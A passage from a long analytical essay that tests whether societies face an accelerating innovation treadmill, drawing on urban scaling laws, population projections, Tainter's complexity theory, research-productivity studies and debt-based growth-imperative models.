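Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that a city of a million people has about 50 years before the blow-up, and that people must innovate before then. They use this version of the formula:

t ≈ E ÷ ((β − 1) × R) × 1 ÷ N^(β−1)

If E/R is 20 years and β is 1.1, the first part of the formula is 20 ÷ 0.1, or 200 years. For a million people, this is divided by a million to the power 0.1, which is about 4, giving about 50 years. Ten million people would have about 40 years, and eight billion would have about 20 if the formula applied to the whole world.

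The estimate needs β to be near 1.1, and small changes in β make a large difference.

| β | 1 million people | 10 million | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50 years | 40 years | 20 years |
| 1.15 | 17 years | 12 years | 4 years |
| 1.2 | 6 years | 4 years | 1 year |

All these values of β are within the range that the paper reports for income, output and invention. The growth equation needs the exponent for "resources", which nobody measures directly. With the exponent for wages (1.12), a city of a million would have about 32 years, but with the one for patents (1.27), it would have less than two. West's forecast of a revolution every year fits the bottom right-hand corner of the table, but the world already has eight billion people and no such yearly revolutions.

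The printed formula also has R where simplifying the equation gives Y₀, so the paper's answer should be multiplied by R/Y₀. Leaving out this factor amounts to assuming that R and Y₀ are equal, meaning that one person living entirely alone could just about get by.

Under this assumption, a city of a million with β = 1.1 would have about four times the resources it needed for upkeep. It would spend the surplus on adding people and grow by 15 per cent a year from the start. Cities of that size rarely grow so fast for long. If the city instead grows by 2 per cent a year, its resources must be about 1.4 times its upkeep, and the full equation then puts the blow-up about 250 years away. The estimate of 50 years therefore depends on an assumption about growth that most cities do not meet. The equation still gives a singularity, but a society with centuries between deadlines would be under little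 pressure to keep speeding up innovation.

### From cities to civilisations

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply the same equation to whole civilisations. They suggest that the internet and other technology are turning the world into one virtually connected city, because people no longer need to live near one another to exchange ideas. If social contact causes superlinear scaling, this global city should scale as other cities do and also need innovations at ever shorter intervals.

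Innovation takes time, because people have to learn what is already known before they can add to it. Eventually the gap between deadlines for new innovations becomes shorter than the time a civilisation needs to innovate. Wong and Bartlett call this "asymptotic burnout". A civilisation that misses one deadline collapses or falls back to a simpler way of life. A war, a plague or widespread misinformation can make this more likely by delaying the next innovation. Even if the chance of missing each deadline were 1 per cent, a civilisation would have only a 37 per cent chance of meeting a hundred in a row.

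Wong and Bartlett call the way out "homeostatic awakening", after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. A civilisation that understood where it was heading could choose stability and well-being over growth, provided it worked out how to do so before it burned out. They offer this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen signs of another civilisation even though the universe seems suited to life. On their account, a civilisation either burns out, and so does not last long, or stops expanding, and so is hard to detect from a distance. Those close to burnout might be the easiest to detect, because they would be changing their planets so drastically.

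They give three examples of small awakenings from recent history: the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the moratorium on commercial whaling. These show that governments can agree to restrain something dangerous, but none involved a society giving up growth in general. Bhutan, which aims at "Gross National Happiness" instead of GDP, is closer to what they have in mind, though they accept that it may be a special case.

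Wong and Bartlett also ask whether a civilisation could keep meeting its deadlines forever. They say it could if β is between 1 and 2, because the intervals between deadlines then add up to an infinite time. If β is above 2, the total is finite and the civilisation has a fixed end date. They suggest that β might pass 2 if exchanges between artificial agents came to dominate the flow of information.

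This threshold is right only if the population rises by the same number of people in each cycle. The populations at the start of each cycle are then in the ratio 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the intervals are in the ratio 1, 1/2^(β−1), 1/3^(β−1) and so on. The intervals add up to a finite total only when β is above 2.

If the population doubles in each cycle, every interval is a fixed fraction of the one before, and the total is finite for any β above 1. With a first interval of 50 years and β = 1.1, the intervals add up to about 750 years. With a first interval of 6.3 years and β = 1.2, they add up to about 49. The equation also implies something closer to doubling than to adding a constant number of people each cycle. By the time a large city is halfway to its blow-up, its population has grown by the same factor whatever size it started at. A civilisation that always innovates at the same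 point in the cycle therefore grows by a constant factor each time. So under the model's own premises, the total is still finite when the exponent is between 1 and 2.

Such sums are not forecasts, since twenty doublings would turn eight billion people into eight quadrillion. Wong and Bartlett call their idea a hypothesis and write that "there is no evidence yet that this idea is true". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) nevertheless build on it in *Save 2050*, which proposes a worldwide forecasting system partly to help humanity through an urban and economic singularity. They think this singularity might coincide with one in AI, though they say that this is not established.

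### Comparing cities is not the same as watching one grow

The growth equation describes one city over time, but its exponents come from comparing many cities at a single date. To use those exponents in the equation, Bettencourt and colleagues have to assume that a city that grows from one million people to two million will come to resemble today's cities of two million.

Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, tested this with wages in 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. When they compared the areas with one another, the exponent was 1.13 in 2006 and about the same in other years. They then followed each area over time and found that, on average, a 1 per cent rise in population came with a 4 to 5 per cent rise in total wages. The areas differed widely, and 1.13 did not describe a typical one.

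Marquis and Barthelemy's simplest example is land. Across 19 cities, built-up area rose with population to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so larger cities tended to be denser. But when they followed each city over time, its area grew roughly in proportion to its population, though in some cities the proportion changed at some point. To see how both can be true, suppose one town has 100,000 people on 50 square kilometres and another has a million on 250. Comparing the two gives an exponent of 0.7. But if each keeps its own density as it grows, its area rises in exact proportion to its population. The exponent of 0.7 then reflects the towns' different histories, since neither became denser as it grew.

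Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found a similar mismatch in China in *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities*. Across cities in 2016, built-up area increased less than proportionally with population, with an exponent of 0.91. But between 2008 and 2016, built-up area grew proportionally more than population in 64 per cent of the cities.

In a 2020 paper, which Marquis and Barthelemy discuss, Bettencourt and other supporters of urban scaling answer that a city's wages also rise over time for reasons unrelated to its size, such as inflation and better technology across the country. If the city's population is growing slowly, these trends make the exponent measured within the city much larger. That exponent roughly equals the exponent across cities plus the ratio of the growth rate of Y₀ (the national trend) to the growth rate of the population. With an exponent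 of 1.13 across cities, a national trend of 3.5 per cent a year and a population growing by 1 per cent a year, the exponent within the city is about 4.6, although the effect of size is still only 1.13.

This explains the gap quite well, and removing the national trend sometimes brings the exponents together. Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2020), in *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities*, removed the trend for more than 5,000 Brazilian cities. The exponents within cities then clustered around the exponent across cities for GDP, but not for the length of the water network. Marquis and Barthelemy object that the exponents agree only after the national trend is subtracted, so the agreement does not show how any actual city grows.

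Neither side's position supports the blow-up times. If Marquis and Barthelemy are right, there are no grounds for putting 1.13 into an equation about a single city. If the 2020 paper by Bettencourt and others is right, Y₀ keeps rising for reasons that have little to do with a city's size, but the growth equation holds it fixed within each cycle. Using 4.6 instead would be no better, because it would give a city of a million people a blow-up time of far less than a second.

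Growing cities may still become richer per person. *Scaling trajectories of cities* (Keuschnigg, 2019) found in detailed Swedish wage data that when a city's population doubled over time, its average wage rose by 9.4 per cent. Between cities at one date, twice the population went with an average wage only 3.9 per cent higher. The pattern was less reliable in places with fewer than 75,000 people, but it is evidence that growth itself brings some of the advantage of size, and that the advantage doesn't only reflect cities' different histories.

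### Where does a city end?

The exponents also depend on where researchers draw a city's boundary. Someone who lives in a suburb and works in the centre adds to the city's output but may not count in its population. The American figures use metropolitan areas, which include places that many people commute from.

In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and colleagues defined the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of ways, varying the minimum population density and share of commuters a place needed to count as part of a city. Most of the quantities they examined rose in proportion to population however they drew the boundaries. When a quantity rose faster or slower than population, its scaling exponent changed considerably with the boundaries.

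This is a serious problem for the growth equation, because its conclusion depends on how far β is above 1. Lowering β from 1.2 to 1.1 lengthens the deadline for a city of a million from 6 years to 50, and at exactly 1 growth is exponential and there is no deadline. Estimates of β that shift by 0.1 when city boundaries are redrawn are too imprecise to distinguish these cases. The broad observation that big cities are usually richer per person than small ones does not need such precision, so it still holds.

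### The equation needs more people

Even if β were known exactly, the intervals would shrink only as long as N grew. The growth equation guarantees that N will grow because it turns every surplus into more people. Malthus made much the same assumption when he expected births to stay high as long as there was food.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a famous forecast of this kind. They fitted a curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and found that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact date was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years either way (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The curve was a serious fit to the data, but it gives more than 60 billion people for 2024, when there were 8.2 billion.

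Von Foerster did not expect the curve to hold. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, notes that the 1960 paper suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat", like a thermostat for population. Something like this has happened. Population reached two billion in 1927, about 120 years after it reached one billion. It took another 47 years to reach four billion, and 48 more to reach eight. Doubling times have stopped getting shorter, and current projections do not show another doubling.

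The United Nations' latest projection, made in 2024, is that world population will peak in the mid-2080s. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) reports from the same figures that the population will pass ten billion in 2061, so the last 0.3 billion before the peak will take more than twenty years, whereas the most recent full billion took about eleven.

World population may peak sooner than the UN projects. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that global fertility has already fallen to about the level needed for each generation to replace itself, which they put at 2.2 children per woman. They expect population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. One reason to think the UN's projections are too high is that 37 countries recently recorded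 1.65 million fewer births than it had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a separate downward trend in each of 219 countries out of 236, and none of these trends was levelling off, according to the abstract of their paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

Singapore shows how badly the growth equation can fail. It is one of the richest cities in the world, so it should have a large surplus to support more people, but its women had an average of 0.87 children each in 2025. The government has set aside close to seven billion Singapore dollars for marriage and parenthood incentives in 2026 and still expects the number of citizens to start shrinking by the early 2040s. In the equation, a city above the minimum size cannot shrink. Its population stays level only if resources exactly match upkeep, and any surplus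 sets off runaway growth.

If the formula does apply to the whole world, with β at 1.1, a rise in population from 8.2 to 10.3 billion would shorten the interval between deadlines from 20.4 years to 19.9. Even at β = 1.2, the interval would shorten by less than 5 per cent. If the population then declined, the intervals would get longer.

Individual cities will keep growing for longer than the world's population does, partly because they can draw people from the countryside, while the world as a whole has no such source. The United Nations expects about two-thirds of people to live in cities by 2050, up from just over half now. The only population these projections leave out is Wong and Bartlett's artificial agents, and nobody has yet shown that machines exchanging data scale the way people in cities do.

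### Growth without more people

A defender of the treadmill argument can reply that population size is the wrong measure, because a population of constant size can still use more energy and earn more every year. In the equation, people can put their surplus toward a higher R, the resources each person uses, instead of toward more children. Bettencourt and colleagues worked out a version in which R varies, and Wong and Bartlett report that its results are much the same.

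But in that version, too, the singularity comes from a growing population. If the population is level, a separate rule has to set how fast R rises, and city exponents do not provide one. The record does not suggest that R's growth rate keeps increasing. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century. This is exponential growth, for which the equation has no singularity.

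West blurred this distinction in his 2011 talk by saying that exponential growth requires accelerating cycles of innovation. In the 2007 equation, only growth faster than exponential requires them. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year doubles every 35 years. If each major innovation doubles the size of economy that the available resources can support, the economy needs one every 35 years, and that interval does not shorten.

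Each of these innovations has to add twice as much output as the last. An economy that doubles four times is sixteen times its original size, and the fourth doubling adds eight times as much output as the first. A finite planet may not be able to sustain such growth in energy or material use, whatever the exponent. But the need for innovations of the same proportional size at regular intervals would become a runaway need only if each doubling were harder to achieve than the last, so that researchers had to work ever harder to keep to the same schedule.

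## Is each new invention harder to make than the last?

The third premise of the treadmill critique is that each new invention takes more people and money than the last. If so, a society has to work harder every year even if it needs inventions at a steady rate. An archaeologist and several economists have argued for this premise, using very different evidence.

### Tainter's theory of complexity

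The archaeologist Joseph Tainter gave the broadest version of this argument in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Tainter calls a society complex if it has many specialised parts, such as officials, soldiers, engineers and courts, and rules that make them work together. Societies solve problems by adding parts, such as a garrison, a canal authority or a tax office. Each addition takes energy and labour, because somebody has to feed and pay the people who do the new work. People tend to use the most effective and least demanding solutions first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same effort.

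Suppose a kingdom has 100 units of spare grain a year. Raiders threaten to take 60, and a border guard that costs 10 stops them. Then pirates threaten to take 30, and a fleet that costs 15 stops them. Then bandits threaten to take 20, and a police force that costs 18 stops them. Each defense saved more grain than it cost, but the kingdom now spends 43 units a year to keep what it had and has only 57 left for the next problem. Tainter thinks such a society eventually becomes likely to collapse, meaning it quickly loses most of its complexity. A shock it could once have absorbed exceeds its reserves, and its people notice that their taxes buy very little.

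Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, argues that societies became complex because they had to solve problems, so saving energy will not be enough. Many people assume instead that cheap energy allowed societies to become complex, and that they could therefore choose to live more simply. In *Sustainability of Complex Societies* (1995), Tainter had already suggested that part of the answer was to develop more energy for solving problems. This is close to the argument about cities, in which a new source of energy postpones collapse.

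### The Roman case

Tainter's best-known example, in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (1996), is the Western Roman Empire. The empire ran on each year's sunlight, as crops, firewood and animal feed, and taxed its farmers heavily, so it had little in reserve for emergencies. When a war came, Tainter explains, emperors often put less silver in the coins to make more of them. The main silver coin was almost pure under Augustus, the first emperor, but by about 270 it contained less than 5 per cent silver.

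In the third century, constant invasions and civil wars led the emperors to double the size of the army and enlarge the government. They paid for this with masses of worthless coins and by seizing supplies. Diocletian, who became emperor in 284, roughly doubled the number of provinces and collected much of the tax in goods. These measures preserved the empire, but in Tainter's account they brought Romans nothing new, and taxes became so heavy that peasants abandoned poorer land, leaving fewer people to support the army. The western half broke up during the fifth century.

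The main objection is that the eastern half had the same laws, much the same taxes and a similar bureaucracy, yet it lasted until 1453. Historians such as Peter Heather put more weight on outside enemies. The Huns drove the Goths and other peoples towards the Roman frontier, and in 439 the Vandals captured Carthage, which cost the western government some of its richest sources of tax revenue. Archaeologists have also found that the countryside in many provinces was prosperous in the fourth century, which is hard to reconcile with ruinous taxes.

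A defender of Tainter can reply that the eastern Roman Empire was richer and easier to defend, so it had larger reserves. Tainter also points out that it survived a later crisis, in the seventh century, by simplifying its army and government. Invasion and small reserves may both have contributed to the western empire's collapse, since an invasion is harder to survive with an empty treasury. But testing whether reserves explain collapse or survival requires measuring them independently of the outcome, and ancient records rarely allow this.

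### Patents and the people behind them

Rome's emperors mostly added soldiers and tax collectors, so their troubles are weak evidence that inventing gets harder. Tainter later extended the theory to research, arguing in *Nexus of Population, Energy, Innovation, and Complexity* (2016) that innovation, like complexity, has diminishing returns and so cannot support the present population indefinitely. Menegat (2024), in *Energy, urbanization, and complexity*, reaches a similar view and suggests that the past two centuries of innovation form one long S-shaped wave, the kind that speeds up, then slows down and levels off.

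*Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter, 2010) looks for diminishing returns in American patent records. Gilbert's *The End of Invention?*, an article from Tainter's university, reports on a search through three million patents. In the mid-1970s, patent applicants were commonly individuals or small groups. Since then, the average team has grown a great deal and the number of patents per inventor has fallen steeply. Tainter concludes that innovation is becoming "either unproductive or unaffordable".

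Teams have grown by other counts too. The average American patent had 1.7 inventors in 1975 and more than 2.5 in later years. The economist Benjamin Jones attributes this to a "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, people have to learn more before they can add to it, so they specialise, start inventing later in life and need colleagues who know the rest.

Patents per inventor is a rough measure, however. It gives a slightly better razor the same weight as the transistor, and it depends on whom companies choose to name as inventors. If a company starts listing three people on each patent instead of two, its patents per inventor fall by a third, even if the work is the same.

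### How many researchers does growth take?

Four economists, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, avoided this problem by measuring what research achieves. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat economic growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is the number of researchers, estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. Research productivity is growth per researcher, so if effort rises and growth does not, research productivity has fallen.

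Computer chips are their clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35 per cent a year. This pattern is known as Moore's law. In the 2017 working paper that preceded the article, Bloom and colleagues calculate that the research effort behind this steady growth rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by 6.8 per cent a year.

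The working paper gives similar calculations for crops, medicine and the whole American economy.

| Field | Years | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Maize, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Maize, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Wheat, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 2-fold | down 3.8-fold |
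| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Cancer, counting all publications | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold |
| Cancer, counting clinical trials | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 4.8-fold |
| Heart disease, counting clinical trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

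Research productivity nearly always falls, but the size of the fall depends heavily on which research counts. For cancer, the fall is slight if every publication counts as effort and nearly fivefold if only clinical trials do. Some fields also had periods when productivity rose. The years of life saved per cancer trial increased between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

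Individual fields might decline while new ones keep opening up, as electricity did after steam, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole economy. They measured growth by total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain. By this measure, research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so the United States has had to double its research effort over the same period just to keep growth steady.

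### The growth equation

Economists describe this pattern with an equation for how technology grows:

dA/dt = α × S × A^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises per year, S is research effort and α (alpha) is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) sets how past ideas affect new ones. If φ is above 0, past ideas make new ones easier to find, as when computers help people design better computers. If φ is below 0, past ideas make new ones harder to find, perhaps because earlier researchers have already found the easy ones. If φ is 0, past ideas make no difference.

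Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = α × S × A^(φ−1)

If φ is 1, the last term is always 1, so the same number of researchers produces the same percentage growth forever. If φ is below 1, the last term shrinks as technology improves. To keep g constant, S has to grow fast enough to cancel this:

growth rate of S = (1 − φ) × g

Even if past ideas help, with φ at 0.5 for instance, steady percentage growth still needs ever more researchers.

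Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1 − φ is 3.4 for the whole American economy, so φ is −2.4. At that estimate, for technology to improve by 1.5 per cent a year, research effort has to grow by 5.1 per cent a year (3.4 × 1.5), doubling about every 14 years.

The table compares this with other values of φ. Its last column assumes that research effort stops growing today, in which case growth falls to g ÷ (1 + (1 − φ) × g × t) after t years, where g is the starting growth rate.

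| φ | Yearly rise in research effort needed for 1.5% growth | Time for effort to double | Growth after 100 years if effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | never | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.75% | 92 years | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 46 years | 0.6% |
| −2.4 | 5.1% | 14 years | 0.25% |

Research effort cannot keep doubling every 14 years. If 3 per cent of a fixed workforce does research, five doublings would raise that share to 96 per cent in about 70 years. A growing population could supply more researchers, but the world's population will probably peak this century. AI might do some of the research instead, which would change this calculation considerably.

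Even the bottom row of the table shows a slowdown, not a collapse. With constant effort and φ at −2.4, growth halves in about 20 years, but after a century technology is still 1.7 times as good as at the start, compared with about 4.5 times under steady growth. In this equation technology never gets worse, because researchers only add to it and no discovery decays.

The equation also explains why research productivity fell so quickly for chips, although their diminishing returns are the mildest that Bloom and colleagues found. For chips 1 − φ is only 0.2, but the technology improved by 35 per cent a year, so research productivity fell by 0.2 × 35, or 7 per cent a year. Some of the fall is therefore a result of rapid progress, as high demand for better chips led researchers to use up the easier ideas quickly.

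### What counts as an idea?

These results measure progress in percentages. Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that this choice predetermines the answer. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than falling 18-fold. They also point out that Bloom and colleagues use percentages for chips and crops but a fixed number of years for medicine, because life expectancy rises roughly in a straight line.

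Bloom and colleagues replied in 2021 that ideas have no natural unit. They study percentage growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards, and they say nobody has shown that such growth can continue without more research.

The right measure for the treadmill critique depends on what the society needs. If it needs technology to improve by a constant percentage each year, any φ below 1 means it needs ever more researchers. But if it needs a fixed amount of improvement each year, research gets harder only when φ is below 0. When φ is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds a larger amount every year, so fewer and fewer people can meet the need. Chips, with φ at 0.8, are in that range. The American economy as a whole, at −2.4, is far below it, so the reliability of that estimate matters a great deal.

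Guzey and colleagues think the estimate is poor because total factor productivity is a bad measure of innovation. In the United States it fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. Free services such as Wikipedia hardly appear in the figures, however useful they are.

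These serious flaws make −2.4 very uncertain, but they probably do not reverse the basic finding. American research effort rose 23-fold, so for research productivity to have stayed constant, true growth would also have had to rise 23-fold, and statisticians are unlikely to have missed that much. Guzey and colleagues show that four assumptions, such as a loss of talented engineers to software companies, could turn the 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips into a rise. Yet even they find it implausible that doubling the number of transistors took no more researchers in 2014 than in 1971.

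In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy finds considerable agreement about the data despite the fierce debate. Constant research effort has not produced constant percentage gains, and economists disagree mainly about why.

### Have ideas slowed, or their use?

Research effort could bring less growth because researchers have fewer good ideas or because companies get less out of the ideas they have. In the treadmill critique's terms, invention could have become harder in the first case and innovation in the second.

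In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked census records on American firms to patents and research spending from 1977 to 2021, as Coughter explains for SSTI, an American innovation policy organisation. They found that firms now get more patents for each unit of research. Firms whose patenting grows faster also still raise their output per worker faster, by about as much as they used to. But the growth that firms achieve apart from patenting has declined.

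Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might have become harder to sell rather than harder to find, possibly because competition has weakened or knowledge spreads more slowly between firms. If that is right, more researchers would not cure the slowdown by themselves. Governments could address these causes, whereas nobody can replenish the easy ideas that earlier researchers found.

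The result depends on patents being a fair measure of ideas. American courts became friendlier to patent owners in the 1980s, and companies often patent minor changes to block competitors. A firm could therefore get more patents from the same research without having more ideas.

It can be true alongside the finding by Strumsky and colleagues that patents per inventor have fallen, if companies now name more inventors for each unit of research they pay for. In that case the fall may partly reflect how companies credit inventors, and it is weaker evidence that inventing has become harder.

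### The dispute over disruptiveness

There are other measures besides patents and productivity. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, list five measures of research productivity and find that they do not all rise and fall together. For example, researchers publish far more papers each than they used to, but there is no matching rise in breakthroughs.

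The disruption index is a well-known attempt to measure breakthroughs using citations. It treats a paper as disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on, as if it had made that work obsolete. The index takes the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, subtracts the number that cite both it and its references, and divides by the number that cite either. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1.

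In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruptiveness scores of papers and patents had fallen sharply. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, puts the fall at about 90 per cent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and about 80 per cent for patents between 1980 and 2010.

Critics think much of this decline comes from the data. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) blame papers for which the database lists no references. Such a paper automatically scores 1, because later papers can't cite it together with references it doesn't have. If databases miss more references in old papers, the past looks more disruptive than it was. Reference lists have also become longer, which lowers the score even if the research is just as original.

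Park, Leahey and Funk returned to the question with two colleagues in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which lists 105 studies. They report that the large majority found a decline. In reply to Holst and colleagues, they say that the fall remains significant in the critics' own data and is as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. Some of the studies do not use citations, and they found similar declines in the wording of patents, the features of cars and Japanese woodblock prints. But many of the 105 use the same few databases and variants of the same index, so they are not 105 independent confirmations. There are also exceptions to the decline, as AI research became more disruptive after 2014 and highly disruptive patents recovered after 2008.

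The disruption index itself is in doubt. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested eight versions on 10.7 million papers, measuring how often each ranked a paper connected with a major honour, such as a Nobel Prize, above another paper. The original index did so only 47 per cent of the time on average, slightly worse than chance. Citation counts did so 95 per cent of the time. The best of the newer versions reached 88 per cent, but it rated review articles, which summarise other people's work, as more disruptive than original research. Prizes are an imperfect guide to disruptiveness, as Zhou and colleagues admit, but an index that does this badly is weak evidence.

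Even a real fall in the average disruption score would not mean fewer breakthroughs. In one study of 41 million papers, listed by Wu and colleagues, the share scoring above zero fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. The average fell because researchers published so many more ordinary papers. A constant number of breakthroughs is enough for a society that needs only a steady supply, though it is bad news for anyone who wants breakthroughs to increase with the number of researchers.

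Whether a decline would be inevitable is also disputed. Sobkowicz notes that grant reviewers tend to mark down the most novel proposals. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* suggests that we may simply have become worse at finding ideas. If so, better institutions could recover some of the lost productivity.

### When harder ideas matter

*Draft for comment*, an essay for the Roots of Progress website, argues that ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation. Rising difficulty does not imply a treadmill either, because a society whose needs are shrinking can cope even if each solution is harder to find than the last.

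Need and difficulty together change the total effort by a factor of k × c from one round to the next, where k is the follow-on ratio and c is the effort needed to solve one unit of problem, compared with the round before. If c is 1.5, each unit takes 50 per cent more effort than in the previous round.

If k is 0.3 and c is 1.5, each round takes 45 per cent as much effort as the last, so the effort shrinks toward zero even though ideas keep getting harder. If k is 0.9 and c is still 1.5, each round takes 35 per cent more effort than the last. If k is 1, which is the upkeep claim, any rise in difficulty makes the effort grow without limit.

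Protecting wheat from disease could require more and more breeders. If they need a new resistant variety every ten years and each takes twice as many breeders as the last, the number of breeders has to double every decade just to maintain harvests.

The growing difficulty of breeding crops matters less for raising yields, because the need for bigger harvests should level off once population and diets stabilize. In other fields, ideas may not be getting harder to use, as the long fall in the price of solar panels suggests.

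If each invention is harder to make than the last, meeting even a steady need for invention takes more and more work, but the difficulty cannot create the need. The need has to come from side effects nearly as large as the problems inventions solve, from a growing population, or from an economy that has to keep growing whether or not anyone wants more goods.

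## Does an economy built on debt have to keep growing?

If debt forces an economy to grow, a rich society cannot decide that it has enough. Hornigold hints that debt does this in a remark about compound interest, and critics of the banking system have argued it at length. Most economists who have modelled the question conclude that interest-bearing debt is not a growth imperative by itself, meaning that an economy with such debt need not become unstable or harmful if output stops growing. But public debt, pensions and jobs are harder to manage without growth.

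### Where does the interest come from?

Richard Douthwaite, a writer on economics and the environment, gave a well-known version of the popular argument. Banks create most money by lending. When a bank lends someone 100, it adds 100 to the borrower's account without reducing anyone else's. At 5 per cent interest, the borrower owes 105 a year later, but the bank created only 100. Borrowers as a group can therefore pay only if somebody takes out a new and larger loan, and the economy has to grow to support the larger loans. Douthwaite concludes that "the economy must grow continuously if it is not to collapse" (quoted in Jackson and Victor, 2015, *Credit creation and the ‘growth imperative’*).

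Borrowers can pay interest in an economy that isn't growing, because the same money can be used for more than one payment. Suppose that the only money in a village is the 100 that a bank has lent to a baker at 5 per cent. The baker spends it on wages and flour, the villagers spend their earnings on bread, and the 100 comes back. The baker pays the bank 5 in interest. The bank pays this to its staff and owners, who buy bread with it, so the baker has 100 again and can repay the loan, partly with the same 5 that paid the interest. If the baker renews the loan instead, the same 5 can be used to pay the interest every year while the village bakes the same number of loaves.

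A debt grows without limit if the borrower never pays the interest. At 5 per cent a year, a debt of 100 grows to about 13,000 in a century. But most borrowers pay interest as it falls due, and lenders soon stop lending to those who don't.

### What if the bank keeps some of it?

The answer changes if the bank spends only 4 of the 5 and keeps 1 as a cushion against bad loans. The villagers now have 99, and the baker cannot repay 100. The village can have 100 again only if the bank lends another 1. If the bank keeps 1 per cent of its loans every year, the debt has to rise by about 1 per cent every year, and the village's income has to rise as fast, or the debt will eventually become too large to service. That income could rise through higher prices rather than more bread, because the debt is owed in money.

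The best-known academic model of a growth imperative comes from the Swiss economist Mathias Binswanger. *Is there a growth imperative in capitalist economies?* (2009) assumes that all money is credit and that production takes time, so firms borrow to pay for wages and materials before they have sold anything. Banks hold back part of their profits to build up capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The money they hold back never reaches the firms' customers, so firms as a group make a profit only if new lending more than replaces it. If growth falls below a certain threshold, firms make losses and some of them close, which starts a downward spiral. The threshold can fall to zero if banks pay out all their profits, but Binswanger rules this out because banks have to keep enough capital.

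But it is unclear why banks would have to keep adding to their capital. Regulators require capital in proportion to risky loans, at 8 per cent or more under the international rules, so a bank with 100 in risky loans needs 8 in capital. If its lending isn't growing and it keeps 1 of its earnings each year, it has enough after eight years and can then pay out everything it earns. *Consistency and Stability Analysis of Models of a Monetary Growth Imperative* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2016) found that in models like Binswanger's, banks' capital has to rise even when their loans do not, and that the models' accounting is inconsistent. Banks need more capital because lending grows, so this need cannot be why lending has to grow.

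Bad loans do not make growth necessary either. If a borrower defaults on a debt of 1, the bank loses 1 of its capital and has to hold back 1 of its later profits to replace it. The debt is gone, but the money the borrower spent is still in other people's accounts. Once the bank has rebuilt its capital and lent 1 to somebody else, debts and deposits are back to their original levels.

Binswanger (2015) replied to two other critics that their own papers confirmed a growth imperative, which suggested that the finding was robust. Their agreement supports the finding only if their models do not share the disputed assumption about bank capital.

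### Savers who never spend

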